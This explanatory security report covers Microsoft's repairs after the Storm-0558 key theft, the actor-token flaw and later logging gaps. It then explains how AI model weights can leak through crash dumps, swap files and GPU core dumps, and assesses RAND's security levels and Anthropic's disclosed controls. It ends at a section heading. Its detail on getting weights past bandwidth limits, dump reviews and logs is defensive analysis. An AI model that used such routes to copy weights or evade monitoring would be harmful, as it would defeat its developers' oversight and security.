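Microsoft said in its *September 2024 progress report* (2024) that it had finished moving the keys that sign access tokens into hardware security modules, devices that hold a key and sign on request. The move covered consumer accounts and Entra ID, Microsoft's login system for organisations, in its public and US government clouds. Every access-token signing key then in use had been created inside the new system.

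In April 2025 Microsoft reported that it had moved the consumer signing service to confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor encrypts, and was moving the Entra signing service too. By November 2025 it had moved about 95% of the machines that sign Entra tokens, according to a summary on Microsoft's documentation site.

The table matches the reported repairs to the failures of 2023.

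| Failure in the 2023 case | Reported repair | Status and date |
|---|---|---|
| Staff had stopped rotating consumer keys | Automatic rotation without human involvement | Complete, September 2024 |
| The key may have been in memory that software could copy to a file | Hardware security modules; signing in confidential virtual machines | Key storage complete, September 2024; consumer signing moved by April 2025; about 95% of Entra signing machines by November 2025 |
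| Staff could take dumps out of production | Restricted access to production crash dumps | Complete, September 2024 |
| Mail systems did not check which login system had issued a token | One standard library for checking tokens | Share of Entra tokens for Microsoft's own applications: 73% in September 2024, 90% in April 2025, over 94% in November 2025 |
| Services accepted tokens that Microsoft had never issued | Private data in genuine tokens, used to detect forgeries | Limited use, September 2024 |
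| One key could sign for all consumer customers | Separate keys for smaller groups | In place for "many key types", November 2025 |
| No log showed the key leaving | Two-year log retention; alerts on any interaction with signing-key systems | Identity systems by September 2024; six of seven major log categories met the retention minimum by November 2025 |

Automatic rotation, proper token checks and forgery detection limit the harm from a stolen key however the thief got it. They are the most valuable repairs here because so little is known about the theft. However, the percentage for token checks can make token checking look more complete than it is, because an old service that handles few tokens barely affects the figure even if it checks them badly.

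The change to crash dumps matters only if the key left production in a crash dump or a similar file. In its March 2024 correction, Microsoft said its debugging process now prohibited taking such material out of production. In the September report, it said only that it had "completed a program to restrict access" to production dumps. That is a weaker claim, since a company can restrict who opens a dump and still let some dumps leave production.

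Microsoft keeps the security logs of its identity systems for two years, which it says covers the whole life of its current signing keys. The Board recommended keeping them longer, until two years after a key expires. If someone read a six-month key on its first day, a flat two-year limit would have Microsoft delete the record 18 months after the key expired, six months sooner than the Board recommended. Rotating keys more often reduces this gap.

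In July 2026 Microsoft reported that phishing-resistant multifactor authentication protected 99.97% of pairs of users and devices at the company. This makes it much harder to log in with a stolen password, but it does not stop a thief who steals a token after the user has logged in, and Storm-0558 got into the corporate network in 2021 with a replayed token. Microsoft's work on devices addresses token theft more directly. By November 2025 the company was moving higher-risk staff to locked-down virtual desktops, which leave less on a laptop for malware to steal.

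### How the hardware keeps a key out of a dump

With a hardware security module, the signing program sends the module only h, the number it computed from the token's text. The module uses the secret number d to compute the signature, s, and returns it. If the program then crashes, its dump can contain h and s but not d. Neither h nor s helps a forger, because anyone who has the token already has s and can compute h.

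The device also makes it easier to rule out copies of the key. When CalyxOS (2026), a project that makes a version of Android, redesigned its signing process, it noted that nobody can verify how many copies of a key file exist or who has them. A hardware module makes extraction extremely hard, though the project warned that an intelligence agency with physical access might still manage it.

An intruder who takes over the signing program may not need the key, because the program can be used to make the device sign a forged token. This is still better for the defender than a stolen key, because the intruder can no longer sign once the company shuts them out, and the device can log each request. A thief with a copy of the key could keep signing after being shut out, and the device would have no record of it.

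An ordinary virtual machine shares a physical server with others, and the software that runs the server can read its memory. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the memory so that neither this software nor the server's administrators can read it. If the server crashes, or an administrator saves the machine's memory from outside, the resulting file contains only encrypted data.

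Inside the virtual machine, however, programs use their memory normally. If the signing program crashes there, the machine's own copy of Windows could write the key to a dump in readable form. Microsoft also uses virtualization-based security, a Windows feature that isolates part of the memory from the rest of the operating system. A key kept in that part should also stay out of an ordinary dump.

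It is unclear whether Microsoft's hardware modules compute every signature or sometimes release keys to the signing machines. Wiz had suggested that Microsoft's scale might make signing in hardware impractical. When Microsoft announced the initiative, it planned to keep keys encrypted "during computational processes" as well as in storage and in transit, SecurityWeek reported. That plan and the move to confidential virtual machines make the most sense if the signing machines hold keys in memory at least some of the time. If they do, protection against dumps depends partly on how Microsoft has set up Windows inside those machines.

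Microsoft has since designed a security chip that sits inside its cloud servers and could make signing every token in hardware more practical.

According to the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, senior Microsoft engineer Mark Russinovich has described moving token signing into confidential computing as a way to protect the company's data from its own infrastructure. Unmitigated Risk (2026), a security blog whose author supports confidential computing, argued that researchers find more flaws in the technology every year. Its author also thought that attestation, in which a machine proves what software it is running, did not work at scale.

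### Free logs and CISA's guidance

Microsoft began adding formerly premium logs to its standard audit product in September 2023 and finished in June 2024, according to CISA's *Microsoft Expanded Cloud Logs Implementation Playbook* (2025). CISA wrote the guide with help from Microsoft and several government departments, including State and Commerce. Federal agencies got a first version in February 2024, and a public version followed in January 2025.

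The guide shows administrators how to switch on the logs, check that entries are arriving and send them to monitoring software. It works through scenarios such as an intruder searching email for passwords. CISA did not suggest thresholds for alerts, because normal activity differs between organisations. Customers therefore still have to work out what is unusual in their own mail, as the State Department's security staff did before 2023.

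When CISA announced the change for federal agencies, it said companies should supply good logs "at no extra charge or additional configuration". Microsoft had not fully met this standard by January 2025. Large organisations' licences had auditing on by default, except for two logs that customers had to activate. Microsoft's Business Basic, Standard and Premium plans included auditing, but it was off by default, although Microsoft planned to change this. Small companies had to find the setting themselves, though they are the least likely to have someone who knows about it.

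CISA also stated as fact in the guide that Storm-0558 obtained the key in late 2021, but cited no source for the date. Microsoft does not know when the key was obtained, and the intrusion it suspects led to the theft ended in August 2021.

It is unclear whether CISA ever carried out the yearly check of cloud providers that the Board recommended. Microsoft published its own scorecard in September 2024. It listed 17 recommendations as applying to Microsoft or to cloud providers in general. Microsoft marked two as complete, both on corporate culture, and 13 as in progress, including those on key security, log retention and correcting public errors. For the remaining two, on notifying victims, it wrote "Eager to collaborate".

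### The logs Microsoft lost in September 2024

On September 2, 2024, Microsoft's monitoring agents, the programs that collect log entries and send them to central storage, began to fail. Microsoft's fix for a bug in its log collection service had triggered another bug in the agents. Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs* reported that Microsoft noticed the problem on September 5 and took two more weeks to introduce a workaround that was only partly effective. The workaround was to restart the agents or servers from time to time. Techzine dated the full repair to September 30.

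Some of the data is permanently lost. The gaps affected Entra sign-in and activity logs, alerts in Microsoft's Sentinel monitoring product, and signing records from a service customers use to sign software. A customer who was breached that month might have no record of how the intruder logged in.

Microsoft said a security compromise had not caused the failure. John Sheehan, a corporate vice president, told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had fixed the problem by rolling back a change and had informed all affected customers. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont disputed that all of them had been informed, because he knew of two customers who had lost data and had heard nothing from Microsoft.

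Microsoft published its first progress report on September 23, after the workaround but before the date Techzine gave for the full repair. In it, the company reported that over 99% of its network devices had central log collection with two-year retention. The lost logs do not contradict that figure, because they came from other systems. But a retention policy cannot preserve an entry that never reaches storage, and a device can count as compliant while the software that collects its logs is failing.

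### The actor-token flaw

*One Token to rule them all*, by the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema, describes a flaw that could have given an attacker control of almost any organisation's Entra directory. Mollema found it in July 2025 while preparing conference talks. The flaw involved actor tokens, an undocumented kind of token that Microsoft's services use to act for a user when they communicate with each other.

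Exchange, for example, could get an actor token signed by Microsoft's login system and wrap it in another token that named a user. The outer token had no signature, so anyone who held the actor token could name any user in the outer one. An actor token worked for 24 hours, and nobody could revoke it. It also bypassed the access rules that organisations set for their users.

This should still have limited an attacker to one tenant, the separate directory that each organisation has in Entra. But Azure AD Graph, an old interface for managing those directories, did not properly check which tenant an actor token came from. Mollema got a token in a test tenant, put another tenant's ID in the outer token and expected the interface to reject it. Instead, it returned an error that the user did not exist in that tenant. When he supplied the ID of a real user there, the interface returned the data he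 requested. He tested this only in tenants he was allowed to use.

An attacker could find a tenant's ID from public information. Finding a user's ID was harder, but Microsoft had assigned these IDs in sequence, and Mollema estimated that guessing one would take minutes to hours. The attacker could then look up an administrator and impersonate them.

The flaw resembles the one that let Storm-0558 into government email. In both cases, a service accepted a valid Microsoft signature without checking that the signer had authority over the account. The actor-token attack needed no stolen key because Microsoft's own login system signed the token, so hardware security modules and key rotation would not have stopped it.

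Mollema found that the attack could leave almost no trace. Microsoft did not log when actor tokens were issued, and any such log would have belonged to the attacker's tenant anyway. Services could create the outer tokens without contacting Entra, so Entra had no record of those either. Azure AD Graph did not log read requests, except in a very limited preview that Mollema had not seen in any customer's tenant. An intruder could therefore have copied lists of users, security settings and some disk-encryption recovery keys, and the victim would have had no record of it.

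Changing data usually created a log entry, which paired the impersonated administrator's login name with the display name of a Microsoft service such as Exchange. Mollema used this odd combination to write a search for past abuse, but the search cannot find an intruder who only read data.

Mollema reported the flaw on July 14, and Microsoft released a fix worldwide on July 17. In August it stopped applications from using their own credentials to get actor tokens for Azure AD Graph, and in September it published the flaw as CVE-2025-55241. According to Practical 365's *Death by Token*, Tom Gallagher of Microsoft's Security Response Center said the company had also sped up existing work under the Secure Future Initiative to retire the old protocol. If so, Microsoft was already working on the affected system when an outsider found the missing check before it did.

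Microsoft also said that its internal telemetry showed no abuse. In the Practical 365 article, Paul Robichaux asked how Microsoft could know that when nothing logged the use of the tokens. Microsoft's statement may be based on internal records that customers cannot see, but, as in 2023, nobody outside the company can check it.

### Logging gaps found since

Two cases disclosed in March 2026 involve security logs that customers thought they had. In one, from February 17 to November 17, 2025, some Entra sign-in events did not reach Defender for Cloud Apps, a Microsoft product that looks for suspicious logins. *New Microsoft Defender Revelation Reopens Troubling Quality Questions* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) reported that Microsoft deployed a fix on November 30 and told customers on March 16, 2026.

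Microsoft said the events had remained available in Entra itself and that customers did not need to do anything. That differs from 2024, when the data was lost. But a customer who kept sign-in logs for 180 days could by then look back only to mid-September 2025, so events from most of the nine months would have been unavailable.

The other gap was in Copilot Studio, which Microsoft's customers use to build AI agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) tested actions that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged and found that four types left no log entry. An intruder with editing rights could have removed an agent's login requirement, turned off the recording of its conversations and published the changed agent without leaving an audit record. Microsoft rated the problem "Important" and fixed it by early October 2025, and Datadog confirmed that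 all four types were then being logged.

When Datadog tested again in November, two of the four were missing or appeared only occasionally. Microsoft said in March 2026 that its engineers could not reproduce this. Datadog sells security monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in such findings, but it published its method and Microsoft had accepted the original report. The case suggests that a repair can stop working after someone has verified it.

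### What the completion figures can show

Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) listed 28 objectives, of which five were nearing completion and 12 had made significant progress. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) listed three that had reached their target, three that were nearing completion and 12 that had made significant progress. These claims are modest for a programme then more than two and a half years old, which makes them easier to believe. Microsoft also warned in 2024 that many of its standards would never reach 100%, because the amount of work keeps changing.

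Outside experts were cautiously optimistic about the first report, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft SFI progress report elicits cautious optimism*. A year later, Robichaux wrote in Practical 365's *Practical Protection* that it was hard to tell from outside whether the initiative was working.

The share of machines moved does not translate directly into a reduction in risk. Microsoft had moved 95% of its Entra signing machines by November 2025. If it had 1,000 of them, to use an invented number, 50 had still not been moved. If those 50 could use the same signing keys as the others, an intruder would need to break into only one, so the move would have greatly reduced the number of targets without ruling out the most damaging outcome.

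Microsoft looks for faults as well as counting finished work. Its own attack team tested the new key protections, and the company added further defences as a result. In 2026 it described an AI system that examines a cloud service's code, settings and network for combinations of weaknesses, and reported that its engineers had confirmed over 90% of the findings. This rate means the system raises few false alarms, but it does not measure how many faults the system missed.

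Microsoft wrote in July 2026 that security foundations last only when they are "continuously validated, not periodically audited". Continuous checks are better at catching a repair that later fails, as the one in Copilot Studio apparently did. But outsiders gain little from these checks unless Microsoft publishes the results or lets someone else run them. Outside researchers found the actor-token flaw and the Copilot Studio gaps because they could test those products from their own accounts. Customers cannot test Microsoft's signing system or open its crash dumps that way.

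The figures are therefore reasonable evidence that Microsoft has done much of the work it planned. For automatic rotation, evidence that the work was done is nearly enough, because a key that expires soon is less useful to a thief however it was stolen. The figures are much weaker evidence that Microsoft has closed the route Storm-0558 used, because the company chose its protections partly by guessing what that route was.

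## How model weights in memory can end up in files

A computer must load an AI model's weights into memory before the model can answer a question. Software that diagnoses faults, restarts programs quickly or copes with a shortage of memory can then write those weights to a file. Nobody has shown that the 2016 key left Microsoft in a crash dump, but weights could leave a company by the same kind of route.

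### From encrypted storage to the accelerator

Consider a model with 1 TB of weights, which a company keeps in encrypted storage. Starting the model usually takes four steps:

1. A serving program, which runs the model for users, reads the encrypted weights from storage and gets the decryption key from a key service. Both systems can log the request.
2. The program decrypts the weights in host memory, the ordinary memory of the server's main processor.
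3. It copies the weights to accelerators, the chips that do the model's calculations. These are often graphics processors (GPUs) made by NVIDIA. Each has its own memory, and the program splits a large model among several of them.
4. The accelerators work from their own memory for as long as the program runs, which may be weeks.

The storage system has nothing to log after the first step, so a later copy of the weights made from host or accelerator memory can go unrecorded. A signing key can likewise enter a crash dump without a new request to the key store.

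| File | What creates it | Weights it can contain | Ways to prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash dump of the serving program | The program fails | Any still in its host memory | Turn dumps off, or exclude the memory that holds weights |
| Crash dump of the whole server | The operating system fails | Any still in host memory, if the dump is complete | Save only the operating system's own memory |
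| Swap file | The server runs short of memory and moves some of it to disk | Parts of the host copy | Turn swap off, encrypt it, or lock the weights in memory |
| Virtual machine image | An administrator saves a running virtual machine with its memory | The host copy, but often not the accelerators' | Save the disk without the memory |
| Restart snapshot | An operator saves a loaded program so that it starts faster next time | Potentially all of them | Encrypt the snapshot and log access to it |
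| Accelerator core dump | A program fails on an accelerator, or an engineer asks for a dump | That accelerator's share | Leave the feature off, or exclude the main memory |

A host crash dump can contain more or less of the model depending on when the crash happens. The program may free its host memory after copying the weights to the accelerators, so a dump from a crash during loading could contain far more of them than one from an hour later. Some serving software also moves weights back to host memory while a model is idle.

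Whether a crash dump contains the weights also depends on how the program reads its files. By default, Linux leaves memory that only mirrors a file on disk out of a program's crash dump. If the program reads unencrypted weights this way, the dump should omit them. If the program decrypts the weights itself, the readable copy is in its ordinary working memory, which the dump includes. Encrypting stored weights is much safer than leaving them readable on disk, but it does not protect them from a dump and can make the dump more revealing.

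The operating system may also swap decrypted weights from memory to disk without notifying the serving program. The weights can stay there after the program ends, until something overwrites them.

Restart snapshots are the most complete copies. Loading 1 TB takes time, so an operator may prefer to save a program that has already loaded its model. One way is to copy the accelerator's memory back to the host and then save the whole program to disk. The operator keeps this file on purpose, so it may last longer than a crash dump. But the operator also knows it contains the model and can protect it like the original, whereas staff may think of a crash dump only as a record of a fault.

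### What NVIDIA's core dumps contain

According to NVIDIA's *CUDA-GDB* manual, the company's GPUs do not produce crash dumps, also called core dumps, by default. An engineer can turn the feature on with a setting that the program reads when it starts. The driver then writes the GPU's state to a file if, for example, the program tries to use memory it isn't allowed to access.

Unless the engineer restricts it, the dump includes all the memory regions the driver can access, according to NVIDIA's *Coredump Attributes Control API*. These include global memory, the GPU's large main memory, which holds the weights. The dump also contains compiled code that the GPU was running.

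*CUDA Core Dump* (Kaichao You, 2025) describes how developers of vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, use core dumps to find bugs. Language models occupy almost all of a GPU's memory, so a full dump would run to hundreds of gigabytes, which the article calls impractical. To save space, it recommends five settings that leave out global memory and several other regions, which also keeps the weights out of the file.

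NVIDIA's manual and programming reference describe the most important of these settings, `skip_global_memory`, differently. The manual says it stops the driver from dumping global memory. The programming reference says it leaves out global data "that does not belong to any context", where a context is roughly one program's state on the GPU. Read literally, the second description could mean that a program's own weights stay in the dump.

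*Tracing Hanging and Complicated GPU Kernels Down To The Source Code* describes a later test that supports the manual. The test used all five settings on a small program that had data in global memory, and the driver's log reported writing 0 bytes of global memory. The test did not involve a language model, so a company should still look for the same line in its own system's log and check the size of the file.

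Leaving weights out of the GPU's dump does not remove them from the host's dump. After the GPU dump is complete, the driver by default makes the host program abort, which can produce an ordinary crash dump. NVIDIA has a setting to prevent the abort, but Kaichao You advised against it because, in the vLLM developers' experiments, it could make the system ignore GPU errors and continue with corrupted data. It is safer to let the program stop and control the host dump through the operating system's settings.

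The default location is also a problem, because the driver writes the file to the program's working folder unless an engineer chooses another. Serving programs often run in containers, isolated environments that the operator deletes when a job fails, and the dump would be deleted too. One suggested fix is to save dumps to a persistent folder. This is sensible for finding bugs, but if the dump contains weights, they stay on disk after the container is deleted.

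The most cautious option in NVIDIA's programming reference records the details of an error without creating a dump. A program can also ask the driver to notify it when a dump starts and finishes, with the process and device numbers. A company could use these notices to log every GPU dump, including copies of the weights that the weight store cannot detect, but the notices would not show who later opened the file.

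A company also has to control who can change the settings. Values an engineer sets before the program starts permanently override values the program sets for itself. This lets an operator force safe settings on a badly written program, but it also lets an engineer under pressure to fix a fault override a program's safe settings.

Full dumps from live services should be uncommon. Turning the feature on slows the GPU even when nothing fails, and You recommended using it only after engineers can reliably reproduce an error, which they would normally do away from the live service. But to reproduce the error, someone may have copied the real model to a less protected test server, which would put the weights at risk before any dump is made.

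Developers often don't need to copy the real model to find a bug. For example, a bug in vLLM appeared with the model GLM-4.5V because a piece of GPU code assumed that two of the model's dimensions were equal, and they were not. To find the bug, the developers needed to know which piece of code had failed. The bug did not depend on the values of the weights, so a test model with the same dimensions and random weights should have failed in the same way. Faults that depend on particular values, such as a calculation that overflows, are harder to reproduce this way.

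Engineers can also request a dump from a frozen program if they enabled this beforehand. Reading a GPU dump doesn't require a GPU, so an engineer might move the file to an ordinary workstation, much as Microsoft's staff could move crash dumps to the debugging environment.

### RAND's rules for copies of weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sets out an early framework for protecting weights, and later work still uses it. RAND, a US research organisation, interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff of leading AI companies. The framework has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop a more capable class of attacker. SL3 should stop criminal groups and disloyal employees, and SL5 should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

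RAND listed "Additional (Less Secure) Copies of Sensitive Data" among the routes to theft. A company may guard the main copy of its weights well but neglect a backup, a file left over from training or a researcher's temporary copy. The security team may not know the extra copy exists. A crash dump fits this description well because software creates it automatically.

RAND's examples of this route came from outside AI, and none involved a crash dump. In one, thieves stole a laptop with records on 17.5 million veterans and serving military personnel. In another, attackers got into backups of Uber's user data that the company kept in a less secure, non-production environment. RAND also counted one known leak of a leading model, "and arguably two", citing news reports about Meta and Mistral, but it linked neither to a diagnostic file. Concern about diagnostic files is therefore based on how the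 software works, not on a known theft of weights.

At SL2, RAND calls for weights to be stored only on servers with built-in encryption and access control, and never copied to "an arbitrary file on an arbitrary file system". A default GPU dump breaks this rule because the driver writes the weights in readable form to whatever folder it is given.

RAND asks companies either to prevent such copies or to search their networks for them regularly. The company has the original weights, so it can look for exact matches, as it could with a known key. It could search for a few short runs of bytes from each layer of the model, since a run of 64 bytes is very unlikely to appear in an unrelated file. But this search would miss a copy converted to a different number format.

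The rules at SL3 are stricter. Even authorised staff may use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and RAND noted that popular debugging tools do not meet this requirement because they give full access to the weights. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve any deliberate copy of the whole model, and no more than 20 people may be given the ability to make one. An engineer who turns on full dumps can get a copy of one accelerator's share of the weights without going through any of these controls.

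RAND's SL5 would also bar staff from connecting an external device to the isolated network that holds the weights, even to debug a critical fault in production. A company that follows this rule accepts a longer outage to keep the weights on that network.

In 2024 RAND judged that no company could yet achieve SL5. Later work has extended RAND's framework without replacing it. Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit. In a talk, *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), she said the group aimed to make it possible for US AI companies to adopt SL5 within three years. The task force had about 40 members at the time. The institute's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* puts the number at more than 50, including staff of AI companies, chip providers and data centre operators.

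Its first standard, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), adapts a US government catalogue of security controls to AI data centres. It has 43 controls in ten groups and is meant to protect against the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. This version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff because companies have to plan these years ahead, while they can change their dump settings much sooner.

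RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) also proposes a design for data centres that would run models at SL5. It divides the system into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. A diode that let data only enter would stop a dump from leaving through that connection, so engineers would have to study the fault inside the protected part. The model's answers still need a way out, and that exit has to be narrow enough that the weights cannot leave through it.

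In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's levels to the methods that companies use to build their models. They argued that companies can keep weights in a few guarded places, but that methods are spread across code, documents and people's memories. A dump without weights can therefore still give away something valuable, because the compiled code in it could reveal how a company makes its models run faster.

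### A key and a model under the same limit

RAND's suggestions for SL3 include a server where researchers can run any code but can take out only a little data, for example 400 KB an hour. The table shows how long it would take to copy out various secrets at that rate, taking 1 TB as a trillion bytes.

| What leaves | Size | Time at 400 KB an hour |
|---|---|---|
| A 256-bit decryption key | 32 bytes | 0.3 seconds |
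| A signing key, saved with its two primes | About 2 KB | 18 seconds |
| 1% of the weights | 10 GB | 2.9 years |
| One accelerator's share of eight | 125 GB | 36 years |
| All the weights, cut from 16 to 4 bits each | 250 GB | 71 years |
| All the weights | 1 TB | 285 years |

The limit greatly slows the theft of a model but does not protect something as small as a signing key. RAND gives the limit as both 400 kilobytes an hour and about 100 bits per second, but the second figure is closer to 400 kilobits an hour. At 100 bits per second, the signing key would still take under three minutes to transfer and the full model about 2,500 years, so the discrepancy does not change the conclusion.

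RAND included the 4-bit case because models still work fairly well when each weight is stored with less precision. It advised companies to assume that a model's effective size is at most a tenth of the space it takes up in memory. On that assumption, a thief would need to take 100 GB to steal the 1 TB model, which would take 28.5 years at the limit.

RAND also suggests a much looser limit, under which approved researchers could each take out 1 GB a month, with, for example, no more than 50 accounts. An intruder who controlled one account would need 83 years to take a 1 TB model. With all 50, the intruder could take it in 20 months, or a 4-bit copy in five. That is still slow enough for a company to notice, but the quota relies on the company keeping most of the accounts out of an intruder's hands.

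These limits work only if they cover every way out of the server. If engineers send dumps to a debugging environment through a separate connection, the limit on researchers' output does not apply to those dumps. A 10-gigabit network connection could move one accelerator's 125 GB in under two minutes, compared with 36 years through the restricted exit. In the route Microsoft suspected, staff would similarly have moved the key past the barriers because they believed the crash dump contained no secrets.

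RAND's experts disagreed strongly about output limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. At SL4, RAND would have the limits enforced in hardware, which makes them harder to get around by changing a setting.

Because model weights are so large, a company could also protect them by requiring a special review before any diagnostic file larger than 1 GB leaves production. A GPU dump without global memory should normally be small enough to pass without review, and a file at the limit could hold at most 0.1% of a 1 TB model. The rule would not have protected the 2016 key, which could have fitted in almost any file. It would also fail to protect weights if staff split large dumps into many small files to get them through.

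### How useful one accelerator's share would be

If the serving program divides 1 TB evenly among eight accelerators, a dump from one of them contains an eighth of the model. RAND thought that a quarter of a model's weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities, but was unsure whether 1% would be useful at all. An eighth, or 12.5%, lies between the two, and its value depends on how the program divided the model:

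- **A slice of every layer.** A layer is one stage of the model's calculation. The thief would have part of each, but every stage needs the missing parts, so the model would not run properly.
- **Whole layers.** The thief would have, say, the first ten of 80 layers. These turn text into intermediate numbers that only the later layers can turn into an answer.
- **Whole experts.** Many models are mixtures of experts, in which each word passes through only a few of many separate blocks of weights. If the accelerator also had the layers that every word uses, the thief might be able to run a weaker version of the model.

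The third case seems the most dangerous, and RAND also worried about partial theft because of mixtures of experts. In the other two cases, a thief would have to train replacements for the missing seven-eighths, which might cost nearly as much as training a new model. The thief could still learn from the fragment how the company had designed the model.

A thief might also collect several dumps. Suppose each crash produces a dump from one of the eight accelerators, chosen at random. The thief would then need, on average, 8 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/8), or about 22, dumps to get all eight shares. A large service may run the same model on hundreds of servers, so an archive that kept every full dump could reach that number quickly. Deleting dumps soon after engineers finish with them makes this much harder.

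A single fault could also produce all eight shares at once. When a program divides every layer among the accelerators, they all run the same code at nearly the same time, so a bug in that code may crash them together. If full dumps are enabled for each accelerator, the eight resulting files together contain the model. NVIDIA documents a related effect when several programs share one GPU through a particular service. If one program triggers a dump, the others fail too, and each one that has the feature enabled also produces a dump.

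### The decryption key and the stolen copy

The large size of model weights protects them less than it seems to, because the key that decrypts them is tiny. RAND requires encryption of at least 256 bits at SL2, and a 256-bit key takes up only 32 bytes. If a crash dump from the host contains that key, a thief who also gets the encrypted weights can decrypt all of them. The company then has the same problem Microsoft had, which is that a small secret could be in almost any file.

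The thief would still have to obtain the encrypted copy, which is as large as the original. But a company may guard an encrypted copy, such as a backup, less carefully because it trusts the encryption. Changing the key afterwards would protect only new copies, because the stolen key would still decrypt the old ones.

A server needs this key only while it loads the model, whereas a system that signs tokens in software needs its key all day. The program can erase the key from memory when loading ends, perhaps minutes later, and a dump made after that should not contain it. But as with signing keys, the programmer has to find and erase every temporary copy too.

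The use of stolen weights is much harder to detect than the use of a stolen signing key. To read email, Storm-0558 had to send forged tokens to Microsoft's servers, and those requests exposed the group. Someone who has stolen weights can run them on private machines without contacting the company again. According to RAND, the thief would otherwise need only computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture, and might be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

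The company also cannot revoke stolen weights as Microsoft could revoke the 2016 key. Even if it retires the model, the thief can still run the copy, which loses value only as the thief gets access to better models.

A company whose weights are stolen therefore has to detect the act of copying. It might learn of the theft later if the thief sells access or publishes the model, but a careful thief would do neither. Logs of diagnostic files are thus more important for weights than for signing keys, even though weights are harder to move unnoticed.

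### Confidential computing for accelerators

RAND made confidential computing, which protects data in memory, part of SL4. Its experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step for protecting weights, but in mid-2024 they did not consider it ready for production. Pattern Labs and Anthropic have since published a paper on using confidential computing to protect both the model and users' data while an AI model runs.

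The weights start out encrypted. The key service releases the decryption key only after the server proves which software it is running. The program then decrypts the weights inside a protected virtual machine and sends them over an encrypted connection to the accelerator, which keeps other software out of its memory.

NVIDIA GPUs running in confidential mode can produce core dumps only in a variant of that mode called devtools mode. In normal confidential operation, engineers therefore can't use the supported method to make a readable dump of the GPU's memory. This is a much stronger barrier than relying on someone to remember a setting.

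The drawback is that engineers lose the tool You recommended for difficult faults. If a fault appears only in the live service, they have to reproduce it on another machine or switch a server to devtools mode. The company should treat such a server as unprotected and not give it the key to the real weights. It could test there with random numbers in place of the weights, or with a public model.

Confidential mode on the GPU does not control files made inside the protected virtual machine. The virtual machine's operating system can still write weights from host memory to a readable dump or an unencrypted swap file, as it can with a signing key. The operator has to turn off or encrypt both dumps and swap.

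The hardware also has weaknesses. NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depend on protected features of the server's main processor to isolate memory and verify code, so a flaw in that processor could undermine the accelerator's protection. Manufacturers of commercial accelerators also don't promise protection against physical attacks, which is a serious gap for a company that rents servers in someone else's data centre and worries about spies among the staff there.

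Current products also do not stop someone from taking data out by combining permitted operations. For example, a company might let a program load weights and write diagnostic information, and let engineers export that information for study. Each step may pass its own check while the sequence carries weights out of the protected system. A 2024 research design for Ascend accelerators checks the order of tasks as well as each task, and removes the need to trust the main processor.

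RAND suggested developing devices for AI, similar to hardware security modules, that would keep the weights inside and return only the results of calculations. Such a device would have to hold a terabyte and do almost all of the model's computation, whereas a signing device only needs to store a few kilobytes and produce short signatures. RAND said in 2024 that companies needed more research before they could run live models at SL5.

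## What AI developers disclose, and what a reviewer should ask

RAND's recommendations for handling copies of model weights are not binding, so outsiders depend on what each developer chooses to publish. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described its weight security several times since 2025. Two of those descriptions, from May 2025 and February 2026, mention neither crash dumps nor how long the company keeps its access logs.

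### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) covers the security measures the company introduced with Claude Opus 4. An appendix to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists ten of the company's weight-security controls. The table combines the two.

| Subject | What Anthropic has stated | What a reader still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | An employee must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval; the permission expires automatically | Whether asking for a crash dump counts as asking for weights |
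| Where weights may go | Technical controls stop anyone writing weights to storage outside the company's security perimeter | Whether these controls recognise weights inside a dump |
| Data leaving secure systems | Limits on outbound bandwidth | The limits themselves, and whether they cover the route a dump would take |
| Logs | Central logging, with automated searches for unusual activity | Whether creating a dump leaves an entry, and how long the company keeps it |
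| Crash dumps and debugging copies | No statement | Everything |

Anthropic may have a rule about dumps that it hasn't disclosed. The company said it had added more than 100 controls by May 2025, but it described only some of them.

Anthropic was more open about which thieves it does not expect to stop. State-sponsored groups that specifically target the company are out of scope, and so are "sophisticated insiders", which it defines as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process weights or who can request temporary access. An engineer who debugs a live model would normally fit that definition. Anthropic does plan for hackers who take over employees' devices, but a group like Storm-0558 would still be out of scope.

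One of the ten controls might have hindered Storm-0558 in 2021, when the group entered Microsoft's corporate network by replaying an engineer's token. Anthropic's systems reject an operation on sensitive resources if the request comes from outside approved network locations, even if the credentials are valid. That should stop a thief who replays a token from another computer, but it would help less if the thief worked through the engineer's own laptop.

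Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the July version of its voluntary safety policy, includes a plan to "comprehensively gather, centralize, and maintain logs" of all critical AI-development activities. The company would use AI to search these logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders. The plan could cover diagnostic files, but debugging a live service may not count as AI development. Anthropic describes goals of this kind as public targets, not firm commitments.

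According to a security blog's reading of the company's next risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report again lists ten weight-security controls. Anthropic attached caveats to six of them, but removed the caveats from the public version and did not identify the six. A reader therefore cannot rely fully on any one control, because it may have an undisclosed limitation.

### Gaps in Anthropic's own records

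Anthropic has disclosed several logging or monitoring failures. None involved the theft of weights, but they show why a reviewer should test a company's claims about what it logs.

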